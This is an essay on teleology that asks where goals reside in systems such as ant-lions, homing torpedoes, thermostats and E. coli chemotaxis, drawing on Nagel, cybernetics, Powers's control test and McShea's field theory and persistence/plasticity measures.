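# Where purpose sits in a system: agents, parts and wholes, and how to tell goal-directed behaviour from mere mechanism

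## What it means to ask where a purpose is

An ant-lion is the larva of a winged insect. It digs a funnel-shaped pit in loose sand, waits at the bottom with only its jaws showing, and eats the ants that slide in. Catching ants seems to be the purpose of something here, but it is hard to say whether that something is the larva, the pit, the jaws, the nervous system that drives the digging, or the whole arrangement of insect and sand.

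Puzzles of this kind belong to teleology, from the Greek *telos*, an end or purpose. A teleological explanation or description appeals to the end that something serves or aims at, as when someone says that swallows fly south to escape the cold. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Teleological Explanations* (2025) points out that purposes, functions and goals all imply a state of affairs that would count as success. A plain account of causes and effects includes no such standard. For example, a kidney that stops filtering blood has failed at something, but a river that dries up before it reaches the sea has not.

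Thinkers have disagreed since antiquity about where such standards come from. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996), Plato traced the purposes of living things to a divine craftsman who made them from an external model of the good, while Aristotle placed the source of an organism's development inside the organism. Both ideas survive in current debates. Since Darwin, though, most philosophers of biology have looked for an account that needs neither a god nor a special life-force. Modern writers begin by separating two meanings of "purpose".

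### Goals and functions

A goal is the end state that a behaviour or process aims at, whether or not it gets there. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, gives the example of a salmon swimming home to the stream where it hatched, which has dried up. The salmon still has the goal of reaching the stream, but an account of goals based only on the states animals actually reach would leave that goal out.

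A function is what a part or trait is for. Functions and goals often coincide, so it makes little difference whether we call attracting mates the function of a bird's dance or its goal. But while we can ask what a stag's antlers are for, Okasha points out that it makes no sense to ask what their goal is. He builds on the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr, who observed that structures such as antlers involve no movement. Goals belong to activities and to the things that carry them out. Antlers can play a part in the stag's activities, but they don't pursue anything by growing on its head.

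Goals and functions also differ in how easily they transfer to the whole animal. If the goal of a swallow's migration is to reach a warmer place, then that is also the swallow's goal in flying south. But we would not infer from the function of a stag's antlers that the stag itself has that function. Okasha limits the point about goals to behaviour, because the goals of internal processes do not transfer to the animal either. Meiosis, the cell division that makes eggs and sperm, may have an endpoint that the animal is not trying to bring about.

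Function is a much more secure notion in biology than goal-directedness. Okasha searched the titles, abstracts and keywords of articles published between 1900 and 2021 for "goal-directed" and "goal-directedness", and found 14,105 articles, only 198 of them in biology journals. Neuroscience and psychology supplied the largest share. The small number in biology means that a philosopher cannot simply look up biologists' agreed definition of a goal. It does not show that biologists do without the idea, since they can attribute a goal without using the word.

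The best-known argument that goal and function can differ even within a single behaviour comes from the philosopher Larry Wright, who in 1973 described freshwater plankton that change their depth during the day. Wright took the goal of this movement to be a roughly constant level of light, and thought that experiments with artificial light could establish this. A lamp can change the light without changing the other conditions that normally vary with sunshine, so if the plankton change depth when it brightens, they are responding to the light itself. But Wright thought the function of the movement was to keep the animals' oxygen supply constant, since oxygen normally varies with sunlight.

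Okasha corrects the biology. Light is the main cue for the movement, but oxygen is unlikely to be why the movement is an advantage. The leading hypothesis is that it keeps plankton away from predators. Wright's main point still holds, because the cue (light) is still different from the benefit (safety).

Okasha resists a further claim of Wright's, that a behaviour's function may be a downstream consequence of its goal. Suppose that a behaviour *b* brings about a goal *g*, which in turn brings about a beneficial consequence *c*:

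*b* → *g* → *c*

If a goal *g* leads to a consequence *c* that helps the animal survive or reproduce, then *g* helps too. Either could therefore be called the function, and choosing between them is partly a matter of convention. Goal and function are clearly distinct only where the benefit accompanies the goal without resulting from it. Okasha puts the plankton in this class, but they may not belong there. Dim water may itself hide a small animal from fish that hunt by sight, in which case the benefit results from the goal more directly than he allows. Even so, an experiment with a lamp over a tank can show what the plankton track, while showing what they gain requires a study of what kills them in a lake.

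### Mechanisms, and why a goal needs no cause in the future

A mere mechanism is a causal process that does not aim at an end. Every goal-directed system also works by some mechanism. A person reaches for a glass using nerves and muscles, and describing how they work does not show that she had no goal. Similarly, a biologist who traced the circuits behind the ant-lion's digging would learn how the digging happens, but not whether it has a goal.

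In *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, McShea and Babcock (2024) argue that the choice between mechanism and teleology is a false one. They compare two watches. An old mechanical watch that runs slow stays slow until someone resets it, while a modern watch linked to a phone corrects itself. Both obey ordinary physical causes, but on their view only the self-correcting watch is goal-directed. They explain the difference by appealing to the field of signals around the watch, which is controversial. But one can accept the contrast without that explanation, since both watches plainly have mechanisms and the difference must lie elsewhere. The general position is much older. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Boyle, writing in the seventeenth century, took William Harvey's work on the circulation of the blood as evidence that mechanical and teleological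 explanations are compatible.

Discovering a mechanism can, however, refute a claim about *how* an animal pursues a goal. *Portia* spiders take detours to their prey, losing sight of it on the way. They seem to survey the terrain before setting out, which looks like planning. Okasha reports experiments that found a simpler procedure, in which the spider chooses its direction at each moment by whether it sees horizontal lines. This undermines the idea that the spider plans its route, but it gives no reason to deny that the detour is aimed at the prey.

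Some of the confusion comes from the phrase "goal-directed", which has two established uses. In the philosophical debate of the mid-twentieth century, an insect's flight towards a light was a standard example of goal-directed behaviour. Researchers on animal cognition use the phrase more narrowly, for behaviour caused partly by an inner state that represents the goal, and they treat the same insect as a standard example of behaviour that is not goal-directed. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about the insect and still seem to contradict each other. The wider use is the better starting point because it does not decide by definition which creatures qualify.

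The older worry about goals concerns time. An ant falls into the pit after the larva has dug it, so if catching ants explains the digging, a later event seems to explain an earlier one, and causes do not work backwards. Mayr listed this among four reasons why teleology remained controversial in biology. The others were that it brings in a special life-force, that it attributes minds to things without them, and that it conflicts with mechanistic explanation. According to the encyclopedia's summary, the last objection rests on the life-force and the backward causation, so little of the supposed conflict is left without them.

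The salmon swims toward its dried-up stream but never arrives, so its arrival cannot be what makes it swim. Whatever moves it must already exist while it is swimming. In a person, the cause may be an intention, which comes before the act. Mayr proposed an inherited program that exists before the process begins, and engineers point to the gap between a system's present state and its target. Accounts of functions usually appeal to what a trait did in the past, for example in an animal's ancestors. These proposals compete, and each has its critics, but all of them put the cause before the effect.

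A description can mention a goal that plays no part in the explanation. Hennig (2011), in *Teleonomy*, uses the example of something falling over. The process is named for its end state, lying on the ground, but that state is still in the future while the thing is falling, and nobody supposes that it is pulling the thing down. Hennig adds that Aristotle, whom biologists often blame for the idea of backward causation, kept final causes (the ends of things) apart from efficient causes (what sets them going). The example shows that describing a process by its end state need not imply backward causation, but also that such a description establishes little. Hennig holds that every description of a process mentions an endpoint in this way, even descriptions of how particles move. If so, mentioning an endpoint cannot distinguish the pursuit of a goal from mere mechanism, and the distinction must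 rest on something else.

In 1958 the biologist Colin Pittendrigh suggested calling end-directed systems "teleonomic", so that biologists could say they were directed toward an end without treating that end as an efficient cause. Hennig shows that later writers have used "teleonomy" in several other senses. McShea and Babcock regard the new name as a cosmetic change and keep "teleology".

### Four questions in one

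"Where is the purpose?" sounds like one question, and people who argue about the ant-lion may well be answering different ones. It helps to separate four:

1. What has the goal? This asks for the bearer of the goal, the thing of which it is true to say that it has it.
2. Where is the control that produces the behaviour?
3. Where did the goal come from?
4. Who or what benefits?

The division into four is this report's own, although the distinctions behind it come from the literature.

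A dog that guards a scrapyard at night has the goal of keeping strangers out. It runs to whichever gap in the fence a stranger tries, and settles once the stranger has gone. Circuits in its brain control this behaviour, but the circuits themselves are not guarding anything. The goal came from a trainer, who worked with tendencies that breeders had favoured for generations. The owner of the yard, asleep at home, benefits. So someone who says the purpose is "really the owner's" and someone who says it is "in the dog" need not disagree, and a neuroscientist who puts it in the brain may be contradicting neither of them.

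The step from brain to dog is the easiest to overlook. Okasha recalls a distinction from the philosophy of psychology between the cerebral cortex, which processes visual information, and the person, who sees the approaching car and gets out of the way. The part that controls a behaviour may not be the thing that has the goal. McShea and Babcock point out that control in any goal-directed system is internal or external only relative to a specified thing. For example, a signal from the dog's brain is external to a leg muscle but internal to the dog.

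A thing's purpose is derived if the thing has it only because a maker, a user or some other system has a purpose, and intrinsic if the thing has it in its own right. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, describes how the debate about living things has long centred on this contrast, with artefacts having derived purposes and organisms apparently having intrinsic ones. He argues that twentieth-century behaviourists, cyberneticians and evolutionary biologists adopted models of purpose based on artefacts, and that these models cast doubt on the contrast. The guard dog is a problem for the view that a goal's origin tells us who or what has it. The dog's goal came from other people, as the fence's purpose did. But if the owner and the trainer both died in the night, the dog would still chase strangers away from the gap, whereas the fence would block them only as a fallen tree might.

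Benefit is an equally poor guide to who has the goal. Okasha gives the example of the liver fluke, a parasite that infects ants and changes their behaviour. Every evening an infected ant climbs a blade of grass and clamps itself to the top with its jaws, where a sheep is more likely to eat it. This benefits the fluke, which needs to get into a sheep to complete its life cycle. Okasha says it is as if the ant were pursuing two incompatible goals, its own survival by day and something close to the opposite at night. One could also say that the climb serves the fluke's goal and that the ant, for those hours, is only the means. The benefit to the fluke is the same on either description, so we cannot use it to decide which is right.

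## The homing torpedo and the marble in a bowl: goal-directedness as a property of the whole system

A homing torpedo is a simpler case than an infected ant, because engineers know what every part of it does and nobody thinks it has a mind. During the Second World War, navies began to use torpedoes that steered by the noise of a ship's propellers. When the ship turned, the torpedo turned after it. The people who launched it wanted to sink the ship, but it is less clear whether the torpedo had a goal of its own.

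In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow held that a target-seeking torpedo has a purpose. According to *The Birth of Cybernetics*, their article grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project failed, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as closing the gap between the current state of affairs and an intended one. The article helped to found cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals.

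Rosenblueth and colleagues looked only at how a thing responds to its surroundings, not at what it is made of. They called its behaviour active if it supplies the energy itself, and passive if the energy comes from outside, as with a thrown stone. Active behaviour is purposeful, on their account, if we can interpret it as heading for a final condition in which the thing stands in some definite relation to another object or event. Something made for a purpose need not behave purposefully in this sense. People build clocks to tell the time, but a clock's hands are not moving towards any final position. The torpedo's final condition is contact with the ship.

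### The loop in the torpedo

The three authors kept the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour under the control of negative feedback, in which the gap between the actual state and the target state drives the correction. In a simple torpedo that steers by sound, the process would go like this:

1. Two underwater microphones sit on either side of the nose. If the ship is off to the right, its noise is louder in the right-hand microphone.
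2. A circuit subtracts one signal from the other. The difference is zero when the torpedo points straight at the noise, and grows as it points further away.
3. The difference moves the rudder, so that the torpedo turns towards the louder side.
4. As the torpedo turns, its microphones turn with it. The difference shrinks, and the rudder returns to the centre.
5. The ship moves, the sound arrives from a new angle, and the difference reappears.

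Engineers call this a loop because the rudder affects what the microphones pick up, which affects the rudder. The feedback is negative because each correction reduces the difference that caused it. If a technician swapped the two wires, the torpedo would steer away from the noise, and every turn would take it further off course.

A correctly wired machine can still miss its target. Rosenblueth and colleagues imagined a machine that chases a moving light and turns too far each time it corrects itself. Each overshoot produces a stronger correction in the other direction, so the swings grow until the machine misses. They saw the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water to the mouth, the hand swings more and more widely until the water spills. They suggested that the cerebellum's main function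 is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

They were less clear about whether every purpose needs feedback. They wrote that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require it, but also described a snake that strikes at a frog too fast for its eyes to correct the movement. Nahas thinks they used "feedback" in two senses, since a signal from the frog sets off the strike, whereas signals from a ship keep correcting the torpedo's course. Okasha reports that Ernst Mayr denied that feedback is the essence of goal-directedness and thought it only made the behaviour more precise. The snake gives his view some support, because it still seems to be after the frog during the fraction of a second when it can no longer change course.

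### Persistence, plasticity and the organisation of parts

Other writers looked for signs of goal-directedness that did not depend on one kind of mechanism. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, trace this approach to Gerd Sommerhoff and R. B. Braithwaite. In 1950, Sommerhoff required a goal-directed system to modify its behaviour in relation to its target. In 1953, Braithwaite proposed that such a system moves towards its goal under a variety of circumstances. Philosophers now usually use two criteria from this debate.

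Persistence is returning to a path towards the goal after being knocked off it. Lee and McShea give the example of a torpedo that follows the sounds of a passing pod of whales, then turns back towards the ship when the whales have gone. Plasticity is finding a path to the goal from many starting points. The torpedo can find its way to the ship whether it is launched from the south or the west. A clockwork car may reach the door if a child aims it well, but it has neither property, because it ends up somewhere else if it starts from a different corner or bumps into a chair leg. Both properties come in degrees, and Lee and McShea have devised numerical measures of them.

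The philosopher of science Ernest Nagel used these criteria to decide what has the goal. Okasha quotes him describing goal-directedness as a property that a system has "in virtue of the organization of its parts". Nagel rejected the view that goal-directedness always comes from an intention, since a tadpole has no intention of becoming a frog. He also rejected the view that it comes from an inherited program, because we cannot observe a program and, he thought, we judge whether something has a goal by watching what it does. Okasha replies that this second argument confuses how we recognise a goal with what it is to have one.

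Nagel set out his own view formally in 1961. Suppose a system *S* is in a state *G* that depends on the condition of its parts *A*, *B* and *C*. Some change in *A* would take *S* out of *G* if *B* and *C* stayed as they were. *S* is directed towards *G* if, when *A* changes in this way, *B* or *C* changes too, so that *S* stays in *G* or returns to it. The more such changes the system can offset, the more goal-directed it is.

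Nagel's standard example was the water content of human blood, which stays at about 90 per cent. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, describes a system whose two main components are the kidneys, which take water out of the blood, and the muscles, which release water into it. After a long drink, the kidneys remove more water and the muscles release less. After heavy sweating, the reverse happens. On Nagel's view, the goal belongs to the whole system rather than to the kidneys or the muscles, because they keep the level near 90 per cent by working together.

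### The marble in the bowl

If you release a marble anywhere on the side of a bowl, it eventually comes to rest at the bottom, even if you disturb it on the way. The marble therefore seems to have both persistence and plasticity, but hardly anyone thinks it is trying to reach the bottom. The same problem arises for a pendulum and almost anything else that settles into equilibrium. Nagel accepted that if all of these counted as goal-directed, the term would apply to nearly every process and so would be uninformative.

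He therefore added a third condition, which he called orthogonality. The variables that govern the system must be independent, in the sense that, within limits, any value of one is compatible with any value of the others at the same moment. No law of physics or chemistry prevents blood from being too watery while the kidneys work slowly, and in some kidney diseases this does happen. The two normally go together only because of how a healthy body is organised. In the marble's case there is no such freedom. If the bowl is round, the force pulling the marble back along the surface is

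*F* = *mg* sin *θ*

where *m* is the marble's mass, *g* is the strength of gravity and *θ* is the marble's angle from the bottom, measured at the centre of the sphere of which the bowl is part. Once we know how far up the side the marble is, we know the force. The correction could not have been different while the displacement stayed the same.

Okasha calls Nagel's independence condition somewhat obscure. Bedau shows that Nagel did not make clear which variables had to be independent of which, and finds a counterexample to each obvious reading.

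| What the condition might require | Bedau's counterexample |
|---|---|
| At least two independent variables | A pendulum on a rubber band, whose length changes with the temperature |
| At least two independent restoring forces | A pendulum with a steel bob that swings above a magnet |
| Restoring forces that also coordinate with each other | The blood, because kidneys and muscles respond to the water level and not to each other |
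| Disturbing forces independent of restoring forces | Most systems that do have goals, because their corrections match the disturbances |

Nagel later revised the condition to allow for matching that the system itself brings about. His example was the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that spread apart as a steam engine speeds up, which reduces the engine's supply of steam. If someone disconnects the governor, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms. So the machine's construction, and not just a law of nature, ties the two together. Bedau answers that the same is true of the marble. If someone smashes the bowl or slices off its sides, the marble no longer returns to the bottom, so its return also depended on how the system was put together.

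Bedau passes over a difference between the two cases. Disconnecting the governor leaves a working engine and a working governor, and each can still vary without the other. Smashing the bowl destroys the slope that produced the force, without disconnecting anything from the marble's displacement. Nagel's condition is more plausible if it requires a separate link between the disturbance and the correction, one that someone could cut while leaving both ends intact. This version would also exclude Bedau's most elaborate example, a pendulum whose rubber band changes length with the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge, because the traffic does not respond to the bob's position.

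Even so, the revised condition probably counts too many systems as goal-directed. Geologists think that warm weather speeds up the chemical breakdown of rocks, which removes carbon dioxide from the air over many thousands of years and so cools the planet again. Something could break this link, such as ice covering the rocks, so the Earth's climate appears to meet the condition. One can accept that the planet is goal-directed to some small degree, or look for a further condition. *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* quotes a passage in which Nagel left open whether the distinction always has an objective basis.

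The 1943 article suggests a different way to exclude the marble. The marble's behaviour is passive, because the energy that carries it back down comes from the push that sent it up, whereas the torpedo has a motor. But Nahas notes that a follow-up paper of 1950 allowed that some passive behaviour is purposeful, such as the movement of a compass needle. It is hard to see why a needle that swings back to north should have a goal if a marble that rolls back to the bottom does not.

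Bedau thinks the missing ingredient is value. The woodpecker's hunt for grubs is good for the woodpecker, but the marble's return to the bottom need not be good for anyone. He imagines an animal whose sense of balance depends on an organ built like a marble in a bowl. The marble would roll as before, but its rolling would now help the animal stay upright, and Bedau thinks this is enough to make the marble part of a goal-directed system. That seems right, but the goal of staying upright belongs to the animal. The marble has acquired a function, like a stag's antlers. The torpedo is also a problem for Bedau's view. If one started up on the seabed decades after the war and chased a ferry, this might benefit nobody, but the torpedo's behaviour would still be goal-directed.

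### A test for what a system controls

In 1978 the control theorist William Powers counted his own work and that of Rosenblueth and colleagues among attempts to treat inner purposes scientifically. He devised a test to find which variable, if any, a system is controlling. The experimenter picks a variable, works out how much a disturbance would change it if nothing opposed the change, then applies the disturbance. If the variable changes much less than expected, something may be correcting it. The experimenter then finds out how the system senses the variable and stops it from doing so. If the system was controlling the variable, the disturbance should now have its full effect.

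In a made-up example, a room loses 100 watts of heat for each degree it is warmer than the outside air, which is at 10 °C. A thermostat holds the room at a set point of 20 °C by turning an electric heater up as the room cools. This takes 100 × (20 − 10) = 1,000 watts. Someone then opens a window, which doubles the heat loss to 200 watts per degree.

- **Expected change:** If the heater stayed at 1,000 watts, the room would settle at 10 + 1,000/200 = 15 °C, a fall of 5 degrees.
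- **Observed change:** The room settles at 19.8 °C, a fall of 0.2 degrees, because the heater's output has risen to 200 × 9.8 = 1,960 watts.
- **With the sensing blocked:** The experimenter seals the sensor in a small box that stays at 20 °C. The heater goes back to 1,000 watts and the room cools to 15 °C.

The heater's output nearly doubled while the temperature hardly changed, which is typical of control. An observer who watched only the heater would see its output change with every draught and might miss that the temperature stayed nearly constant.

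Blocking the sensing is also a useful test for the marble, because the marble has no sensor that we could cover while leaving the slope in place. Without this test, something seems to be correcting the marble's position, since a steady push moves it less in the bowl than it would on a flat table.

The test can also distinguish between variables that usually go together. Suppose someone shuts the window and puts a lamp next to the sensor, keeping it 3 degrees warmer than the room. The room would then settle at about 17 °C, while the sensor stayed at about 20 °C. The thermostat controls the temperature of its sensor, and it controls the room's temperature only while the two agree. Ships in the Second World War exploited the same weakness in torpedoes by towing noisemakers. The lamp over Wright's plankton works the same way.

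### Which part has the goal?

Only the complete loop keeps the room at 20 °C despite the draught from the window, which is a good reason to accept Nagel's view that the goal belongs to the whole. Covering the sensor destroys the control, but so does unplugging the heater or cutting the wire between them, so the test shows that the sensor is necessary but not that the goal is in it. Turning the dial to 17 °C changes the goal without changing anything else, but the set point only determines which temperature the rest of the system maintains. A dial set to 17 °C and left in a drawer is not keeping anything at that temperature. The heater provides the warmth but, without the thermostat, would go on heating a room that was already too hot.

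It is harder to say where the whole ends. The thermostat's loop runs through the air in the room, since the heater can affect the sensor only by warming that air. The torpedo's loop runs through the sea, and perhaps through the ship as well, because the torpedo steers by the ship's noise. Yet we say that the torpedo is chasing the ship, and don't attribute the goal to the torpedo, sea and ship together. One answer is that the goal belongs to the part of the loop that makes the corrections and stays together as its surroundings change. The torpedo carries its microphones, circuit and rudder wherever it goes. This answer works less well for a thermostat in the hall and a boiler in the cellar, where the boundary seems to be largely a matter of convenience.

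Nahas thinks cybernetics leaves out something more basic. On his view, a goal needs an agent from whom it originates and who benefits from reaching it, so a torpedo's purpose can only be derived. A defender of the system view can reply that a machine's goal may differ from anything its makers wanted. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, reports an example from the 1950 paper in which a weapon turns out to be organised to kill innocent victims, contrary to its designer's intentions. We might predict what such a weapon will do next by studying its feedback loop, but not from the designer's intentions. This reply establishes that the weapon's behaviour has a direction of its own, but not that anything matters to the weapon, which Nahas thinks a real purpose requires.

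### Goals that send no signal

Rosenblueth and colleagues wrote that reaching a goal requires signals from the goal. Lee and McShea recount the philosopher Israel Scheffler's 1959 objection that people can pursue a goal that doesn't exist. People have searched for the Holy Grail and for the philosopher's stone, which alchemists believed could turn base metals into gold. The alchemists' search had a goal, even though no such stone existed to send them a signal.

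The best reply is that feedback does not need a signal from the goal. If a thermostat is set to 20 °C and the room is at 17 °C, the signal comes from the room as it is, and the thermostat compares it with the set point. The phrase "signals from the goal" suits a torpedo, whose target makes a noise, but not feedback in general. An alchemist could similarly test each substance he made against what the philosopher's stone should be able to do, and carry on until one passed. This reply puts a standard for success inside the alchemist, and some philosophers have concluded that the goal must always have an inner representation, though Tugby doubts that simple systems literally have any.

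Douglas Ehring argued in 1984 that Nagel's account cannot handle impossible goals, because it requires a system to be able to adjust itself to reach its goal. For example, a thermostat might be set to 40 °C with a heater that cannot warm the room above 30 °C. The heater is already at full power, so if someone opens a window, the temperature falls by the full expected amount and Powers's test detects no control. A supporter of Nagel can reply that if it were 35 °C outside, the heater would bring the room to 40 °C and then ease off, which shows that the system was directed towards 40 °C all along. But this reply works only if the goal can be reached in some conditions. Mathematicians have known since 1882 that nobody can construct a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compasses. An amateur who tries has a goal that she could not reach in any conditions.

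### Why behaviour may not settle which goal it is

Scheffler also described a cat crouching in front of a mousehole from which no mouse emerges. Since the cat catches nothing, its crouching is compatible with waiting for a mouse, a bird or something else to eat. Tugby considers the obvious reply, that we should look at what the cat would do in other circumstances. On this analysis, the cat's goal is to catch a mouse if and only if, were one to come out of the hole, the cat would catch it, overcoming obstacles as necessary.

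Tugby argues that this kind of analysis runs into the same difficulties as attempts to define dispositions, such as fragility or an electric wire's being live. We might define a live wire as one from which current would flow if a conductor touched it. But C. B. Martin imagined a device, the electro-fink, that cuts off the power at the moment of contact. The wire is live until something touches it, but no current would flow if something did. In Tugby's version for goals, the cat's owner offers it salmon at the moment when the mouse appears. The cat loses interest and would not have caught the mouse, although catching it was the cat's goal until then.

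David Lewis repaired the definition of dispositions by requiring the thing to keep the relevant internal properties for long enough. We could similarly require the cat to stay in the same psychological state. Tugby replies that external interference can still prevent the expected result. A large enough pile of uranium is disposed to undergo a chain reaction, but boron rods can absorb the radiation and prevent the reaction without changing the uranium. Tugby adapts Ehring's example of a bird of prey that always misses slightly and wounds its victims without killing them. If strange shadows throw off its aim, the bird would go on wounding its prey in every encounter, although its goal is to kill.

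On this analysis, a system can also count as having goals it does not have. If someone put down a bowl of cream, the cat would go for it as persistently as it would for a mouse, but it does not follow that the cat is crouching at the hole in order to get cream. Adding "unless something interferes" to exclude all these cases makes the analysis trivial if "interferes" just means "prevents the outcome". It then amounts to the claim that the cat would catch the mouse unless something stopped it, which is true of almost anything.

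Tugby does not claim to have proved that no such analysis could work. He suggests that goal-directedness is a real property of certain complex systems, a kind of power that explains why they would behave as they do in various circumstances. A power is directed at its outcome even if the outcome never occurs, so the cat that catches nothing is no longer a puzzle. But Tugby recognises that impossible goals may still be a problem, since it is unclear how anything could have a power to do the impossible. He also notes that unless a power has to be fairly plastic and persistent to count, most powers might be goal-directed. The marble would then count as goal-directed again, since it presumably has a power to roll to the bottom of the bowl.

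The comparison with dispositions may be less damaging to the behavioural approach than it first appears. People identify fragile glasses quite reliably without a definition that survives every counterexample, and the same could be true of goals. To find out what the cat was waiting for, an experimenter could remove the smell of mice from the hole and see whether the cat left. Offering it cream would reveal little, because a cat will usually take cream.

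## The bacterium in a food gradient: whether direction comes from outside

*Escherichia coli* is a rod-shaped bacterium about two thousandths of a millimetre long. It lives in the guts of animals and swims by turning several long filaments, called flagella, which work like propellers. When food spreads through water from a source, its concentration falls with distance. Biologists call this change in concentration a gradient and the cell's movement along it chemotaxis. The bacterium tends to end up where the food is, even though it has no rudder, unlike the torpedo, and is so short that the concentration hardly differs between its two ends.

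### Running and tumbling

When the flagella all turn anticlockwise, they form a bundle and push the cell forward in a fairly straight line, which biologists call a run. After about a second, one or more of them reverse, the bundle separates and the cell tumbles on the spot for about a tenth of a second. It then sets off in a new, more or less random direction that it cannot control. It can only delay the next tumble, which it does when the food concentration has been rising.

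This requires the cell to compare the present with the recent past. Receptors on its surface bind food molecules, and the more they bind, the less the cell produces of an internal signal that makes the flagella reverse. A slower chemical process then adjusts the receptors until the signal returns to its usual strength, and their adjusted state serves as a short memory. In effect, the cell compares the food concentration over the last second with that over the three seconds or so before. If the more recent concentration is higher, the run continues.

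In 1972 Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland showed that bacteria compare concentrations over time. They suddenly mixed cells of *Salmonella*, a related bacterium, into water with a higher but uniform concentration of an attractive chemical. No direction led to more of it, yet the cells stopped tumbling for a while and swam smoothly, as they would when swimming up a gradient.

### A structure that is there wherever the cell goes

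McShea and Babcock developed what they call field theory to explain how such a cell can be goal-directed. On their view, an entity is goal-directed because it moves inside a larger structure, a field, that directs it wherever it is. The bacterium needs this because the water's resistance and its own imperfect steering keep turning it off course. A bacterium pushed aside is still in the gradient and can keep climbing, which explains its persistence. It can also enter the gradient at any point, which explains its plasticity. The theory also avoids backward causation, because the gradient acts on the cell now, whether or not the cell ever reaches the food.

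Babcock and McShea (2021), in *An externalist teleology*, define a field broadly, as any physical structure that is larger than an entity and contains it. A field can have gaps, and it can be solid, so the wall of a balloon is a field for the gas inside. When one billiard ball hits another, neither is a field, because they are about the same size and neither contains the other.

Some fields are very large. On the theory, the Milky Way is the field for a dung beetle rolling a ball of dung away from the heap at night. The beetle rolls the ball in a straight line, which makes other beetles less likely to steal it. Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, describe an experiment in which researchers fitted beetles with head shields that hid the night sky. These beetles lost their way, while beetles that could see the Milky Way kept to straight lines.

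Caribou migration seems to count against Babcock and McShea's view. Caribou herds migrate partly to get away from mosquitoes, but a mosquito is much smaller than a caribou and bites only one animal at a time. Their answer is that the field is the whole mosquito population, which in the Alaskan Arctic weighs about 44,000 tonnes at its summer peak. The herd is inside this population and moves to where the mosquitoes are less dense, much as a cell might move down a gradient of something harmful.

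These conditions are so generous that anyone applying the theory may find a field wherever there is a goal. Babcock and McShea answer that the concept of a mechanism is just as permissive, but this doesn't remove the worry. A better defence is that the theory excludes some possible systems, such as a car that follows a list of instructions for every turn of the wheel, with no signals from outside. Babcock and McShea think such systems are too fragile to be common in nature, because a single skid would put every later turn in the wrong place.

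### The captain and the ship

A field must also change slowly compared with the movements of the thing inside it. The bacterium compares concentrations a few seconds apart, so if someone stirred the water every second, a rise would no longer mean that the cell had been swimming the right way.

A ship's captain seems to be an exception, because he directs the ship from inside it. Under the theory, the source of direction depends on which entity we choose. If we choose the captain as he walks from the bridge to his cabin, the ship is the larger, stable structure that directs his movements, as it would direct a rat's. If we choose the whole ship, captain included, as it crosses the ocean, the larger structure is the Earth's magnetic field or the signals from navigation satellites.

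This is a sensible way to avoid the apparent exception, but it leaves open who or what has the goal of reaching port. The magnetic field is the same for a ship bound for Lisbon and one bound for Boston. It helps the captain work out the ship's heading, but the captain or the ship's owners choose the port.

### Measuring persistence and plasticity

The measures that Lee and McShea devised can be used by people who reject field theory. To measure persistence, they watch an entity make *N* moves and count the number, *G*, that bring it closer to the goal. Some of these moves would happen by chance, so they also work out *R*, the share of good moves to expect from something moving at random in the same place. Persistence is then

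*P* = (*G*/*N* − *R*) / (1 − *R*)

Persistence is 0 for something that moves at random and 1 for something that always moves closer to the goal. *R* is 0.5 where movement is free along a line, but edges and corners change it. If every available move leads towards the goal, *R* is 1 and persistence is undefined, because something moving at random would also always move closer.

Lee and McShea applied the formula to recordings of *E. coli* in a narrow channel, with a high concentration of an attractive chemical at one end and none at the other. They noted each cell's position every half second. If 52 moves in 100 went towards the higher concentration, persistence would be

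*P* = (0.52 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.04

Lee and McShea found that about 52 per cent of moves were good in most of the channel. That could easily be luck in a sample of 100 moves, but they had more than 20,000 for almost every stretch of the channel. In one stretch, 14,329 out of 27,560 were good. If half the runs go up the gradient and half go down, all at the same speed, the upward runs need to be only about 8 per cent longer to produce this result.

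For plasticity, Lee and McShea plot the length of each path against its starting distance from the goal and fit a straight line with slope *S*:

*Q* = 1/*S*

If each extra unit of starting distance adds one unit to the path, the slope *S* is 1 and so is plasticity. A wandering path adds more, which raises *S* and lowers plasticity. For cells that started within a tenth of the channel's length from an imaginary finishing line across the channel, the slope was 1.401, which gives a plasticity of 0.714. With a finishing line nearer the source of the chemical, the slope was 1.994 and plasticity was 0.502.

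These figures may make the bacteria seem more goal-directed than they are, because Lee and McShea could include only the cells that reached the line. They doubt that this distorted the slope much. But a cell that starts further away has more time to wander off before it arrives, so the long paths that would have made the slope steeper are probably missing most often. Repeating the calculation with cells in plain water would show how much of the result was due to the gradient.

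In the other test, a person searched for a heat source hidden under a metal plate, using one finger and moving along the lines of a grid. The person made 40 searches, each starting at the centre. Persistence was between 0.08 and 0.47 at most distances, and was highest within about four squares of the source, where the person could usually feel the heat. Plasticity was only 0.176.

The set-ups were too different to show that people are more persistent than bacteria but less plastic, and Lee and McShea warn against comparing the species in this way. For instance, they measured the person's starting distance in a straight line but counted the path in steps along the grid. A source three squares across and four squares up is 5 units away but takes at least 7 steps to reach, so even a perfect searcher could not always score 1.

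Lee and McShea nevertheless take the contrast as a sign that persistence and plasticity are partly independent. The contrast is weak evidence for this because the species are hard to compare. Their imagined example is more convincing. Someone who works towards a goal in many tiny zigzags, almost all of which bring her slightly closer, is very persistent, but her path is so long that her plasticity is low.

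They offer no cut-off above which a system counts as goal-directed, and intend the measures for systems that people already agree are goal-directed. Any cut-off low enough to include the bacteria would also include the marble. In a bowl of thick syrup, the marble would move straight to the bottom from any point on the side and score 1 on both measures, well above the bacteria.

### A grain of sand in the same gradient

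Suppose a fine grain of sand is drifting in the channel with the bacteria. The same gradient surrounds the grain and the cells, but it has practically no effect on where the grain goes. The grain has no receptors or memory, which suggests that the bacterium's receptors and memory partly direct its movement.

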